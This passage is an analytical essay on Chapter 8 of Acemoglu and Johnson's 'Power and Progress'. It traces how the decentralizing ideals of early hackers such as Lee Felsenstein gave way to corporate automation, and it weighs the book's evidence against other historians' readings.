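# Power and Progress on the Computer Counterculture: How Its Decentralizing Ideals Gave Way to Corporate Power, and the Warning for AI

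## The early computer hackers and what they hoped for

*Power and Progress* (2023) is a history of technology by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue that technology has no fixed direction and that inventors and firms choose which of its many possible uses to develop. In their view, the gains reach most people only where "countervailing powers" such as unions, regulators and civil-society groups are strong enough to resist the choices of large firms. Chapter 8 applies this thesis to computers. Many of the people who knew computers best in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to give ordinary people computing power, but the industry went on to build tools that companies used to automate and control work. Acemoglu and Johnson see artificial intelligence as the next stage of that shift.

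Acemoglu and Johnson mainly criticize an assumption they call the productivity bandwagon, the idea that wages rise automatically when machines make firms more productive. They argue that wages depend on workers' marginal productivity, which is the output that one more worker or hour of work would add. Marginal productivity can stay flat while average output per worker rises.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Ten people in a workshop make 100 units a day, or 10 each. The owner buys a machine that does the work of five of them and dismisses those five. The other five and the machine still make 100 units, so output per worker doubles to 20. But the owner would gain nothing by hiring anyone back, because the machine already does that person's job. Now suppose the owner had instead bought a better tool that lets each person make 15 units. Ten people would make 150, and an eleventh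 would add another 15, up from 10 before. If the extra units sell, the owner has a reason to hire and rival employers have a reason to offer higher pay. Workers gain in this second case, even though average output rises by only half instead of doubling.

The early hackers matter to the argument because they seemed likely to build helpful tools. Acemoglu and Johnson write in Chapter 8 that an astute observer in the 1970s could reasonably have expected computers to strengthen countervailing powers and make workers more productive.

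### From MIT to Northern California

A hacker was originally someone who wrote programs for the love of it, not someone who broke into computer systems. Chapter 8 opens with a group of hackers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), often-unkempt young men who in 1959 and 1960 stayed up into the early hours writing assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. The journalist Steven Levy later popularized the term "hacker ethic" for their outlook in *Hackers* (1984). They believed that everyone should have free access to computers and information, and they distrusted central authority. They especially despised IBM, then the dominant computer company, which they thought wanted to control and bureaucratize information. Acemoglu and Johnson see something almost anarchist in these views.

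Few people could get near a computer at the time. Lee Felsenstein, an engineer who became one of the best-known Californian hackers, told Kip Crosby in *Oral History of Lee Felsenstein* (2008) that the first computer he saw was a UNIVAC I behind glass in a Philadelphia science museum. In 1963 he took a job looking after the exhibit for $1.54 an hour.

By the early 1970s a second, more openly political branch of hackers had grown up around San Francisco. The local counterculture regarded computers as instruments of government and corporate power, according to the Computer History Museum's caption for *Community Memory terminal at Leopold's Records, Berkeley, California*. Some of its members decided to use the machines anyway. One was Bob Albrecht, whose People's Computer Company was, despite its name, a tabloid newspaper. It first appeared in October 1972 and was read by people who wanted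 to teach programming to children. Albrecht had once worked for the manufacturer Control Data. As far as Felsenstein knew, the company fired him for bringing schoolchildren to trade shows to demonstrate how easy a computer was to use.

Albrecht's circle also ran the Community Computer Center, a storefront in Menlo Park where anyone could play games on a terminal for 50 cents an hour. The games were meant to demystify computers. Felsenstein recalls in *Resource One* that the customers were mainly the children of local researchers and engineers, so it is unclear how much the center demystified computers for the general public.

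Felsenstein came to computers through student politics. According to the Computer History Museum's *Lee Felsenstein*, he took part in the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley in 1964 and was arrested at its sit-in in Sproul Hall. Chapter 8 describes him as a political activist who saw computers as a means of liberating people and liked to quote a line from the science-fiction novel *Revolt in 2100*: "Secrecy is the keystone of all tyranny."

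After 1964 he was looking for a medium. In a 1995 interview for the Computer History Association of California's *The Analytical Engine*, he explained that he had worked on underground newspapers but lost faith in them because they had the same failings as the ordinary press. They sent identical copies out from a single point, and the people running them were tempted to turn them into a spectacle to raise circulation. Then in 1970 his employer sent him to a programming class that used a commercial computer network. The instructors pointed out that the work had just moved from a machine in Los Angeles to one in Kansas City, so distance hardly mattered. They also showed him that typing three asterisks before a file's name opened that file to every user. He realized that this was in effect a way to publish without owning a press.

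Chapter 8's opening account of the hackers names Felsenstein, the writer Ted Nelson, and the software pioneer Grace Hopper, who pressed for decentralized computing inside the Department of Defense. It leaves out People's Computer Company, Community Memory, and the Homebrew Computer Club, where the Californians tried out their ideas. Much of what follows about them rests on Felsenstein's recollections, including his memoir *Me and My Big Ideas* (2024). These are vivid and often self-critical, but he has a stake in how the story is told.

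### A terminal in a record shop

Felsenstein didn't know where to get computers for his network. In 1971 he learned that Resource One, a San Francisco group, was about to get one. Its founders were students who had left Berkeley's computer science department during the protests over the invasion of Cambodia. They started the group in a former candy factory that people from the counterculture had turned into a place to live and work.

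The machine was a secondhand SDS 940 mainframe, a row of cabinets about 24 feet long that needed 23 tons of air conditioning. It was a gift from the establishment that the group opposed. A leasing company provided the computer, and some of the money came from San Francisco business circles. Pam Hardt, one of the founders, cornered the chairman of Bank of America at a retreat and told him that his foundation's donation was too small, and he raised it.

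Resource One first planned to give a common filing system to the Bay Area's switchboards, volunteer services that answered telephone inquiries out of boxes of index cards. Richard Greenblatt, one of the MIT hackers, sketched out a suitable program with the group while visiting. But each switchboard would have had to pay $150 a month for a terminal and then type in all its own files. None had the money, and by then hardly anyone there remembered who Resource One was, so the plan failed. Efrem Lipkin, a programmer whom Felsenstein had brought in, suggested putting a terminal in a public place to see what people would do with it.

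Community Memory opened on August 8, 1973, at Leopold's, a record shop that Berkeley's student government had founded to bring prices down. The terminal was a Teletype, a keyboard and printer in one, inside a cardboard box lined with foam to muffle the noise. Users reached the keys through two holes in the front. A telephone line connected it all day to the mainframe across the bay. An attendant asked passers-by whether they would like to use an electronic bulletin board. Felsenstein expected fear or hostility, but in *Community Memory*, an excerpt from his memoir, he reports that he met it only once and that people usually answered, "Oh—can I use it?"

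To find a message, the user typed a word and pressed the return key, which the group had covered with green tape. The Teletype printed a numbered list of the first lines of every message that carried that word, and typing a number brought up the whole text. To post, the user typed a message and attached whatever index words seemed right. The important design decision was to have no official list of categories, when most retrieval systems of the time made users pick from a fixed set of terms. Greenblatt had shown the group how to let the list grow while people were using it, so the public created the catalog.

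Lipkin had expected notices about jobs, cars and housing, but people also used the terminal in other ways. Musicians moved their notices over from the corkboard beside it, a street poet advertised with sample poems, and someone posted as Dr. Benway, a character from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch*. When members of the project asked where to find good bagels, two replies named shops, and a third gave the phone number of a former bagel maker who would teach the caller to bake them. Felsenstein took that reply as proof that people would teach one another if they had a way to make contact.

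The evidence is weak, as he more or less concedes. Nobody called the bagel maker to find out whether a pupil had turned up. Most index words occurred only once in the database, which the group took as a sign of how isolated its users were from one another. When the terminal moved a few blocks to another shop in early 1974, the musicians did not follow. Even the price of a message is uncertain. According to the Computer History Museum's *An Early Door to Cyberspace*, posting cost a quarter, but Felsenstein remembers coin boxes only on the terminals of the 1990s and says the group never switched them on.

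### Tools that users could master

Felsenstein's best-known idea grew out of a repair. A technician servicing one of the terminals dropped a circuit board, and the lid of a chip popped off. He put the board back and said it would be fine. Felsenstein concluded that maintenance contracts were not worth the money, and the group began to argue about how a machine could survive in public. Lipkin wanted to armor it. Felsenstein took the opposite approach, influenced by *Tools for Conviviality*, a book by the former priest and social critic Ivan Illich that his father had just sent him.

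Illich called a tool convivial if anybody could easily use it, as often or as seldom as they liked, for a purpose of their own choosing. One example was the public telephone, which let anyone with a coin say anything to anyone. Industrial tools, by contrast, reduce the people around them to operators and consumers. He wrote that people need "tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them" (reproduced in the reading notes *Illich 1974*). His distinction resembles the one between the two workshops above, though he cared about autonomy rather than wages.

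Felsenstein was most struck by Illich's account of radio in Central America, where some people knew how to repair radios within two years of their arrival. A curious owner could learn by tinkering with a tube radio, because clumsy experiments might make it overheat but there was some warning before it failed. Felsenstein had learned radio this way as a boy, and he decided that people could learn about computers the same way. He summed up the principle by saying that, to survive in public, a piece of computer equipment "must grow a computer club around itself". Users would have to understand the machine well enough to fix and improve it, and the designer's job was to make that possible.

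He put this into a specification, *The Tom Swift Terminal* (1974), named after the boy inventor in a series of children's books. The design had memory at its center and no processor, since processors were still expensive. One circuit board stored characters from the keyboard or telephone line in memory, and another read the memory repeatedly to draw the screen. The boards plugged into a shared set of wires, called a bus, and would work in any position along it. Someone could start with a simple terminal, add a processor once prices fell, and end up with a full computer. In *Report on the Status of the Tom Swift Terminal Design* (1976), he described the aim as attracting amateurs "who would not otherwise have incentive" to take up hardware.

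By 1975 nobody had built Felsenstein's design. But Bob Marsh, an old college acquaintance, asked him to rework the display for the Altair, the first computer kit to sell widely. Felsenstein produced a board whose memory both the processor and the screen could use. He says that everyone did it that way afterward, and that the board set the standard architecture of the personal computer. He earned a royalty of $10 on each of roughly 10,000 boards. Neither he nor Marsh seems to have seen a conflict between selling things and liberating people.

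Ted Nelson made a similar case to readers who would never build hardware themselves. In 1974 he published *Computer Lib* as one half of a double book, whose other half, *Dream Machines*, covered computer graphics. Acemoglu and Johnson describe *Computer Lib* in Chapter 8 as a kind of handbook of hacking, and quote the street chant it proposed, "COMPUTER POWER TO THE PEOPLE! DOWN WITH CYBERCRUD!" Cybercrud was Nelson's word for the lies that powerful people tell about computers, above all the lie that experts have to control them. A clerk who tells a customer that the computer doesn't work that way is repeating cybercrud, because somebody decided how the computer would work and could have decided otherwise. Acemoglu and Johnson make a similar claim, that technology has no preordained direction.

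### The Homebrew Computer Club

In early 1975 the maker of the Altair sent one to People's Computer Company for review. Lipkin, used to mainframes, could find nothing to do with such a small machine and kept it on a coffee table for a week as sculpture. Fred Moore, a pacifist who had been arrested at a series of military sites, saw more in it. He hung around the Community Computer Center, asking everybody for their contact details and writing them on index cards, because he was trying to build a network of people who would share what they had and knew. He and Gordon French, a programmer, printed about a hundred flyers for a meeting in French's garage.

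About 30 people came to the club's first meeting on the evening of March 5, 1975, including Steve Wozniak, who would design the first Apple computers. Moore's rule of sharing shaped the club from that night. Everyone wrote down their interests and contact details, and the list was sent to all of them as the first newsletter. Marty Spergel, a parts dealer, gave away a processor chip to whoever would take it. Felsenstein told Crosby that Spergel handed out parts hoping they would come back as bigger things.

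At the third meeting, Felsenstein walked out of a lecture and found half the members in the lobby, meeting one another. He took over as chair at the fourth and set out to make these conversations part of the meeting. As he describes it in *Homebrew Computer Club*, each meeting began with a "mapping" session, in which people stood up and said in about 90 seconds what they had or needed. Then came "random access", when everyone went to find the people they had just heard. He had planned several rounds of this per evening, but he could never get people to sit down again after the first.

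Felsenstein, the club's chairman, liked to open meetings by announcing that the club did not exist, since it had no legal form. When some members set up a corporation and others saw a chance to win control of it, he told them that this was his meeting and he could take it anywhere he wanted.

By early 1978 the mailing list had 3,500 names, though the auditorium seated only 274. Felsenstein is impatient with writers who describe the members as hippies. He remembers radio amateurs, junior engineers, a surprising number of doctors and only a few "acid heads". His account is relevant to historians' questions about how much the counterculture had to do with the personal computer.

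### Three meanings of decentralization

Everyone in this story supported decentralization, but not all of them meant the same thing by it. The word can mean spreading out ownership of computers, the ability to change software, or economic power.

Homebrew wanted people to own computers, while Community Memory aimed to give the public access to a single shared mainframe. These aims came into conflict when home computers became common and users asked to dial in to Community Memory from theirs. Felsenstein had helped to design the personal computer, but he resisted these requests until the system closed in 1992. In *Reflections on the End of Community Memory*, he explains that he wanted to keep access equal. Computer owners would have had an advantage over people who walked up to a public terminal, and he feared that the walk-up users would stop coming.

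A person can own a computer outright and still be unable to change the programs on it. The MIT hackers cared most about this control over software. Felsenstein believed for a time that his side had won this argument. In a 1984 passage quoted in Graham Seaman's *Free Hardware Design* (2001), he claimed that IBM had failed with a closed desktop machine and then succeeded with its 1981 PC by following the hobbyists' rules, the first of which was to "make your architecture and executive code as public as possible". That is a weaker demand than the hacker ethic makes, since code can be open for others to build on while its owner keeps the right to change and sell it. Bill Gates had already objected in 1976 to hobbyists who copied his software without paying.

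*Power and Progress* is about the third meaning, power in the economy, where the hackers had the least to offer. Acemoglu and Johnson include Hopper among the decentralizers, but she worked within the armed forces, which, like a company, can give every office its own computer and remain as hierarchical as before. Community Memory and Homebrew met people in their free time, as neighbors and hobbyists, and neither could influence what an employer bought or how it divided the proceeds. A clerk in 1980 could rewrite every program on a home computer and still have no say over the system installed at the office.

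## How Acemoglu and Johnson explain the turn to corporate computing

Workers did not do as well in the computer age as the astute observer of the 1970s expected. In Chapter 8, Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that median real hourly pay in the United States grew by more than 2.5 percent a year between 1949 and 1973, but by only 0.45 percent a year from 1980 onward, while output per worker rose by more than 1.5 percent a year. Compounded from 1980 to 2019, those last two rates would raise pay by about 19 percent and output per worker by almost 80 percent. Labor's share of national income was 67 to 70 percent for most of the twentieth century but fell below 60 percent by 2019.

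Acemoglu and Johnson give several causes for this, including Chinese imports and the movement of jobs abroad, but they put most weight on technology's turn toward automation. Companies also automated quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, but they created new kinds of work for people at the same time, and unions made them share the gains. Both the creation of new work and the power of unions declined after about 1970. In Chapter 8, they attribute as much as three-quarters of the rise in inequality between demographic groups to automation, though the book's notes give a range of 50 to 70 percent. Both figures come from research by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo.

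### Weaker unions, freer companies

In the early 1970s American business seemed to be losing its fight against regulation. Ralph Nader attacked the carmakers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), and within seven years the federal government had passed major laws or set up agencies to deal with car safety, pollution, workplace hazards and dangerous products. Business groups had fought such rules since the New Deal, with limited success. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that business could not win this fight with money alone, because politicians also have to believe that a policy serves the public. The oil shock of 1973 gave business an opportunity. Inflation and unemployment were both high, and many people concluded that the existing system had failed.

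American unions were easier to defeat than European ones. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made them bargain workplace by workplace, so a company that broke its union could undercut its rivals. In Sweden, unions and employers set wages for whole industries. Ronald Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981, and several large private employers followed his example by replacing their own strikers. Union membership fell from 20 percent of wage and salary workers in the early 1980s to 10 percent in 2021. As a result, workers lost bargaining power over pay. They also lost their say over machines, since the postwar unions had pressed companies to provide training and skilled tasks along with new equipment.

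Meanwhile the government grew more tolerant of big companies. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued that the government should leave a dominant firm alone unless it could prove the firm was raising prices for consumers. A corporate-funded institute taught this kind of economics to scores of judges, who then ruled more often against regulators and antitrust enforcement. This affects wages because workers gain from productivity growth only if employers compete to hire them.

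### The Friedman doctrine

Acemoglu and Johnson think that many executives decided how to use their companies' greater freedom by following *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay that the Chicago economist Milton Friedman published in the *New York Times Magazine*. Friedman (1970) argued that executives work for a company's owners. In his view, an executive who holds prices down to fight inflation, or cuts pollution further than the law and the company's interests require, is spending other people's money. He is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers, though no voter has given him that power. Friedman wanted elected governments to pursue social goals and companies to pursue profit.

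Friedman attached conditions to his doctrine that Chapter 8 leaves out. Companies had to obey the law and "ethical custom", and to compete "without deception or fraud". The book connects the doctrine with Enron, the energy company whose profits were found in 2001 to be based largely on false accounts, but Enron plainly broke Friedman's rules. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument here depends on a second economist, Michael Jensen, who wanted companies to tie managers' pay to the value they created for shareholders. Large stock options gave executives a personal reason to push up the share price, and some cheated to do it.

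The best evidence about the doctrine's effects concerns pay. Acemoglu and two colleagues found that American and Danish managers without a business degree passed on to workers about 20 percent of any increase in their firm's value added, while those with a business degree passed on nothing and did no better at raising productivity, sales, exports or investment. Friedman's influence on these managers is harder to show. In *It’s time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from the book, Acemoglu and Johnson say only that such managers cut labor costs "presumably because of the lingering influence of the Friedman doctrine".

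The Friedman doctrine also does not require companies to automate. Friedman accepted that a large employer might improve its town to attract good workers. By the same reasoning, a company that seeks only profit should train its staff whenever training is profitable. The book's explanation of how the pursuit of profit led to labor-saving software therefore depends on managers having come to see workers mainly as an expense.

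### Reengineering and the demand for software

Acemoglu and Johnson find such managers in the 1980s, when Japanese competition in electronics and cars alarmed American companies. The management writers Michael Hammer and James Champy summed up the response in *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993). They thought American corporations had too many middle managers and white-collar workers, and that new software would let companies reorganize without them. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that Hammer and Champy meant more than automation, but the two men also expected few "simple, routine, unskilled jobs" to survive. The complex jobs that remained went almost entirely to people with degrees. Business schools and consulting firms such as McKinsey spread these ideas.

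Office automation was well under way by 1993. IBM was advertising word-processing machines as a way to automate office jobs as early as 1971. In the 1980s and early 1990s, one large bank introduced software that sharply reduced the number of people who processed checks. According to the book, the share of American women in clerical jobs, which paid decently, fell from about 33 percent in 1970 to 19 percent now.

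### Gates's letter to the hobbyists

Acemoglu and Johnson are sure that the early hackers didn't write this software. Felsenstein had summed up the industrial approach he hated as "Design by Geniuses for Use by Idiots". In Chapter 8, Bill Gates, who left Harvard in 1975 to found Microsoft with Paul Allen, represents the turn to corporate computing.

The book quotes one sentence from the letter Gates sent to hobbyists on February 3, 1976, in which he accuses most of them of stealing their software. Gates (1976) begins the letter, *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, by saying that a hobby computer is wasted without good software and that hardly anyone was writing any. He, Allen and Monte Davidoff had produced a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair. The first version took two months, and they spent most of the next year improving and documenting it, using more than $40,000 worth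 of computer time. Hundreds of users sent praise, but fewer than one Altair owner in ten had bought the program, and royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 per hour of work. Hobbyists accepted having to pay for hardware but shared software. Gates asked who could afford to do professional work for nothing. He was writing more programs but saw little reason to release them to people who would copy them.

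This is a serious argument. A program takes a long time to write and almost no time to copy, and the hacker ethic offered no obvious way to pay someone for a year of finding bugs. But his figures prove less than he wanted. Some Altair owners who had not bought BASIC may not have been using it, so the one-in-ten figure does not measure copying. The $40,000 is the value of the computer time, which may not be what he and his partners paid.

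The letter is good evidence that Gates broke with the hackers over who owns software, but it does not show him turning to corporate customers. It does not mention offices, large companies or replacing workers. Gates wanted hobbyists as customers, and he closed by saying that he would love to hire ten programmers and "deluge the hobby market with good software". Less than eight weeks later, he gave the opening address at the first convention for Altair users, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 27th*.

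As evidence of the turn to corporate computing, Chapter 8 notes that Microsoft supplied an operating system to IBM and that, by the early 1990s, Lotus, SAP and Oracle were selling office software to big corporations. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that Gates was determined to make a lot of money and that large companies were the obvious place to make it. Gates's letter to hobbyists suggests another reason, which they do not discuss. If Gates was right that hobbyists would not pay for software, then the hackers' habit of sharing it helped make corporate customers attractive.

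### The digital utopia

Other programmers faced a similar choice in the 1980s. They could keep their ideals or get very rich at companies that were growing larger and more powerful, and Acemoglu and Johnson say that many chose the money. These programmers kept some of the hackers' rebelliousness but directed it at different targets. Their distrust of authority became enthusiasm for "disruption", the idea that upsetting other people's jobs and habits was acceptable and perhaps even admirable. Mark Zuckerberg later made "Move fast and break things" a motto at Facebook.

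Acemoglu and Johnson call the resulting vision the digital utopia, in which a talented few design software from the top down and everyone benefits. It supplied a moral case for automation that the Friedman doctrine lacked. If most people are prone to mistakes at work and a few brilliant programmers can design systems that need fewer workers, replacing workers seems to benefit society. One founder told the journalist Gregory Ferenstein that "very few are contributing enormous amounts to the greater good".

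The evidence for this step is thinner than the evidence on wages. Acemoglu and Johnson date the vision to the 1980s, but most of the statements they quote are much later. Ferenstein published his interviews in 2017, and a line from Gates about looking for technology to fix any problem comes from a 2021 book. These remarks show what some technology leaders came to believe, but not whether such beliefs shaped the office software of the 1980s or people adopted them after the software had made them rich.

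### The case that it was a choice

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the outcome wasn't inevitable, because companies responded to incentives and institutions that differed from country to country and could have been different in the United States. They admit that they can't entirely rule out the opposite view. Computers are good at following fixed steps, so perhaps they were always going to replace people who did routine work.

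Taxes were one such incentive. According to the book, the average tax rate on American labor income has stayed above 25 percent for the past thirty years, while the effective rate on equipment and software fell from around 15 percent to less than 5 percent in 2018.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how taxes can favor automation. For the same job, a worker wants to take home $75 and the owner of a machine wants $90 after tax. With a 25 percent tax on labor, the worker costs the company $100. If the machine is taxed at 15 percent, it costs about $106, so the company hires the worker. If that tax drops to 5 percent, the machine costs about $95 and the company automates, even though the worker would be cheaper without any taxes. A tax gap like this encourages what Acemoglu and Johnson call "so-so automation," which displaces workers while raising productivity only a little. But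 the gap widened from the 1990s, after the wage slowdown had begun, so it may have prolonged the slowdown but cannot have started it.

Their main evidence from abroad is Germany. German industry uses more than twice as many robots per worker as American industry, yet employment in the German car industry rose between 2000 and 2018. American carmakers, whose output followed a similar path, cut employment by about 25 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson credit German institutions for the difference. Managers had to negotiate with unions and explain their decisions to worker representatives on company boards. They were also reluctant to lose workers who had completed three- or four-year apprenticeships. So companies retrained production workers for technical jobs, such as inspecting virtual prototypes, and the share of white-collar and technical occupations in the industry rose from 30 to 40 percent.

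This comparison refutes the idea that more robots must mean fewer jobs. It doesn't show how many American jobs a different policy would have saved, because the two countries differ in far more than their use of machines. Germany was short of young workers, so its companies had their own reason to retrain existing staff. Employment also depends on exports and on where carmakers build their factories. Some German workers also lost out, which the total doesn't show. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge in their notes that robots reduced blue-collar jobs and wages in Germany too, while white-collar jobs increased.

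Robot counts may also be a poor measure of automation. The figures on car jobs come from the German labor researcher Martin Krzywdzinski, who set out to challenge the belief that robots were destroying employment. Krzywdzinski (2020), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Changes in Occupational Structures in the Automobile Industry*, points out that researchers use robot numbers to explain many things without having properly tested the measure. He reviewed hundreds of trade press articles and found that by the 1990s machines already did 90 to 100 percent of the work in most body shops in Europe, America and Japan. The countries differed more in final assembly, which German companies kept trying to automate while American and Japanese companies largely gave up.

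This is hard to reconcile with the book's argument because, in assembly at least, the American companies that cut so many jobs were automating less than the German ones that did not. Krzywdzinski also offers Acemoglu and Johnson some support, citing studies that found narrowly defined jobs and little training in American plants. But he warns that the effects of technology are difficult to separate from those of organization. The German case looks like better evidence that companies can choose how to treat workers when they automate than that German companies chose a different technology.

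A factory in Fremont, California, provides a closer comparison, because its workforce stayed the same. General Motors shut the plant in 1982 after trouble with productivity, quality and labor relations. In 1983 it formed a joint venture with Toyota, which reopened the plant with its previous workers and union leaders. Toyota combined advanced machinery with training and gave workers more initiative. Productivity and quality soon approached the levels at Toyota's Japanese plants. This was only one factory, and Toyota changed many things there at once, but the results make it hard to blame GM's workers for the earlier trouble.

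### The internet as a second case

Chapter 8 is mainly about automation and its effects on workers. Large technology firms appear there as beneficiaries of weak antitrust policy, but the book doesn't discuss their control over information and personal data until Chapter 10. That chapter describes another case of what might be called capture, in which a technology meant to spread power comes to serve those who already hold it.

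The early hopes had some basis. In January 2001, the Philippine Congress decided to disregard critical evidence in President Joseph Estrada's impeachment trial. People passed along text messages, more than a million protesters filled downtown Manila, and the legislators reversed their decision. A decade later, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used Facebook and Twitter during the Arab Spring, when both countries' long-standing rulers fell. Wael Ghonim, a Google engineer who helped lead the Egyptian protests, said, "If you want to liberate a society, just give them the Internet."

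Governments also learned from these protests. In 2011 Chinese censors still allowed most online criticism of the Communist Party and concentrated on posts that might bring opponents together. After 2014 they became far stricter. Local officials who faced unrest bought facial-recognition systems, and some gave the companies that made them huge amounts of data. Those companies then shifted more of their research toward surveillance and produced better systems for officials to buy. Democracies also monitored their citizens. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' calls, searches and messages on a vast scale.

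Advertisers were the decisive customers in the American technology industry. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed Google's search method as a research project at Stanford, without planning to sell advertising. In 1998 an investor, Andy Bechtolsheim, saw that they could and wrote them a $100,000 check. Google soon learned to aim advertisements at individuals by tracking what they did online. Sheryl Sandberg, who had run its advertising program, brought the approach to Facebook in 2008. Social networks could earn even more than search engines because people stayed on them longer, and posts that made people angry or anxious kept them there.

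After the 2020 presidential election, Facebook briefly changed its algorithm to stop promoting misleading stories, and hateful and false posts no longer went viral. But Facebook found in tests that calmer users spent less time on the site, and by the end of December it had changed the algorithm back. The role of choice is easier to see here than in the history of office software, because the same company tried both versions and knew how each affected the time people spent on the site.

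Acemoglu and Johnson's best example of a different path is Wikipedia. It doesn't sell advertising, so it has no reason to keep readers angry or online. Volunteers write the articles, and anyone can edit most of them, but there is also a hierarchy. Administrators can delete pages and block people from editing disputed articles, officials known as bureaucrats oversee the administrators, and an arbitration committee issues binding rulings on conduct. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that a crowd can produce reliable knowledge with the right organization. They are more cautious about social networks. They argue that charging for subscriptions would reduce the need to provoke users, but that people could still build echo chambers and companies might find new ways to make money from misinformation.

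## Other readings of the same history

In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, the early hackers wanted computers to free people, companies wanted them to cut costs, and the companies won. Several scholars of the computer counterculture doubt that the hackers and the companies were ever that opposed. Reviewers friendlier to the technology industry think that ordinary people gained a great deal of power from computers, and that nobody should try to steer what gets invented next.

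### A counterculture that liked business

In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the communication scholar Fred Turner divides the 1960s counterculture into two wings. One marched against the Vietnam War and organized political parties, while the other, which he calls the New Communalists, gave up on politics. Tens of thousands of young people set out to found communes between 1967 and 1970, and they expected small tools and a change of consciousness to achieve what politics had not. The tools ranged from axes and hoes to strobe lights and LSD.

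Stewart Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 to supply the communes. It offered deerskin jackets alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators and the writings of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics. Readers could come to see a calculator, like an axe, as a tool that made its owner more independent. The communes mostly fell apart in the 1970s, partly because people who rejected politics had trouble governing themselves. Brand took their ideals to the computer industry. His associates later helped to create *Wired* magazine, which put the Republican congressman Newt Gingrich on a cover. Turner sees no contradiction there, since Gingrich deplored the hippies' hedonism but shared their enthusiasm for new businesses and their dislike of traditional government. In Turner's view, the New Communalists had embraced business early on, so business did not appropriate their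 ideals.

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, media theorists at the University of Westminster, attacked the same alliance in their essay *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They argued that Silicon Valley had combined beliefs from the left and the right, and that faith in technology held them together, because people who expected machines to free everyone saw no need to choose between the two. The course blog *Michael saved in Pocket* quotes their summary: "In the digital utopia, everybody will be both hip and rich." Acemoglu and Johnson use the same name more narrowly, for faith in top-down software design.

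These ideas also appealed to people with no connection to communes. Streeter (2011), in *The Net Effect*, attributes this partly to the experience of buying a first home computer. In the early 1980s, buyers studied magazines, compared machines and slowly learned cryptic commands until they felt in control. Meanwhile, prices kept falling and new companies appeared. Streeter thinks this experience made free markets feel right because it resembled the economist's picture of separate individuals making their own choices.

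The press told the story the same way. Streeter searched English-language newspapers and magazines from the 1980s and found 791 articles that mentioned Steve Jobs, 417 that mentioned Steve Wozniak, and only 83 that mentioned Mike Markkula, the experienced manager and investor who made Apple a real company. In France, by contrast, the state telephone service supplied people with Minitel terminals, which connected them to a network from the start, so a computer looked less like a private possession. The articles Streeter found are a better guide to what magazines told buyers than to what buyers came to believe, and he grants that many owners never became believers in the market.

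All these writers point to the same political weakness. A personal tool changes what its owner can do but leaves employers and governments as they were. In his essay "Mythinformation" (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner predicted that any computer revolution would therefore be conservative, because the people best placed to exploit a new technology usually have money and position already.

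Turner's history fits Brand better than it fits Felsenstein, who came out of the Free Speech Movement and so belonged to the wing of the counterculture that marched. It may also make the libertarians look more dominant than they were. *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, a review of Turner's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, faults him for nearly ignoring Al Gore and the early Clinton administration, which promoted information networks before Gingrich became speaker of the House.

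### Felsenstein's computers

Felsenstein is therefore the harder test, because he was a political radical, he is the hackers' main representative in Chapter 8, and he designed two commercial computers.

Bob Marsh, for whom Felsenstein had designed the Altair display board, ran a company called Processor Technology. Les Solomon of *Popular Electronics* promised Marsh the magazine's cover if he could produce a terminal within 30 days. Felsenstein first planned something like his Tom Swift design, but adding a processor would cost only about $10 more, so the terminal became a computer. The Sol-20 went on sale in 1976 for $995 as a kit or $1,495 assembled. Processor Technology also sent the circuit diagrams to anyone who paid the postage. By its own estimate, it mailed 40,000 to 50,000 copies but sold only about 12,000 computers.

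Processor Technology could share the Sol's diagrams because most people who wanted the computer still had to buy parts or a finished machine. Gates had no such protection, since a copy of his program worked as well as the original. Despite its openness, Processor Technology stopped making the Sol in 1979 and went bankrupt. It had faced competition from Radio Shack's TRS-80, which cost about half as much, came with a monitor and was sold in hundreds of shops. Felsenstein reused much of the Sol's design in the Osborne 1, a portable computer that sold well after its launch in 1981.

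So Felsenstein did not regard business as the enemy, and nothing about the Sol determined who would buy it or what for. A company could use one to employ fewer clerks. Chapter 8 obscures the commercial side of this history. It quotes Marsh, whom it calls one of Felsenstein's associates, on making the microcomputer "accessible to human beings", and then says that Gates had a different idea, but it does not mention that Marsh was running a computer company. Marsh and Gates were both selling to hobbyists, and they differed over what customers should be free to copy. Acemoglu and Johnson are still right that Felsenstein opposed corporate control over computers, but he had no way to prevent it once a machine was sold.

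By 1984 the hackers were arguing openly about how much they could sell and still be hackers. After reading Levy's book, Brand and his colleague Kevin Kelly invited the people in it to a weekend gathering north of San Francisco, and about 150 hackers came. Turner's *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology* describes the dispute. Richard Greenblatt, the MIT hacker who had helped Resource One, insisted that source code must always be free. Robert Woodhead would give away the tools he used to write games but not the games, because "that's my soul in that product." Bill Atkinson, one of the Macintosh's designers, defended a company's right to keep its code to itself.

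The hackers never settled the question. They agreed that sharing information was a worthy ideal, though sometimes only an ideal, and that a hacker was someone driven to work with computers. In Turner's reading, they had adjusted the meaning of "hacker" to suit the new economics of software. It is hard to say that the hackers as a group either abandoned or fulfilled their ideals, because they kept the name but made its most demanding rule, sharing information, optional. Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that programmers followed the money is plausible, but many programmers did so without feeling that they had changed sides.

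### Ted Nelson and the book's errors

Ted Nelson, who wanted "computer power to the people", fits the picture of a business-friendly counterculture better than Felsenstein does. At a computer fair in San Francisco in April 1977, three years after *Computer Lib*, he was plainly excited to predict that small computers would soon become "a full-blown consumer market". He also planned a system for hypertext, text that readers navigate by following links, in which readers would pay the writer for each use. This would have made property rights more exact than any that existed, and Streeter describes it as the dream of a mathematically perfect property system.

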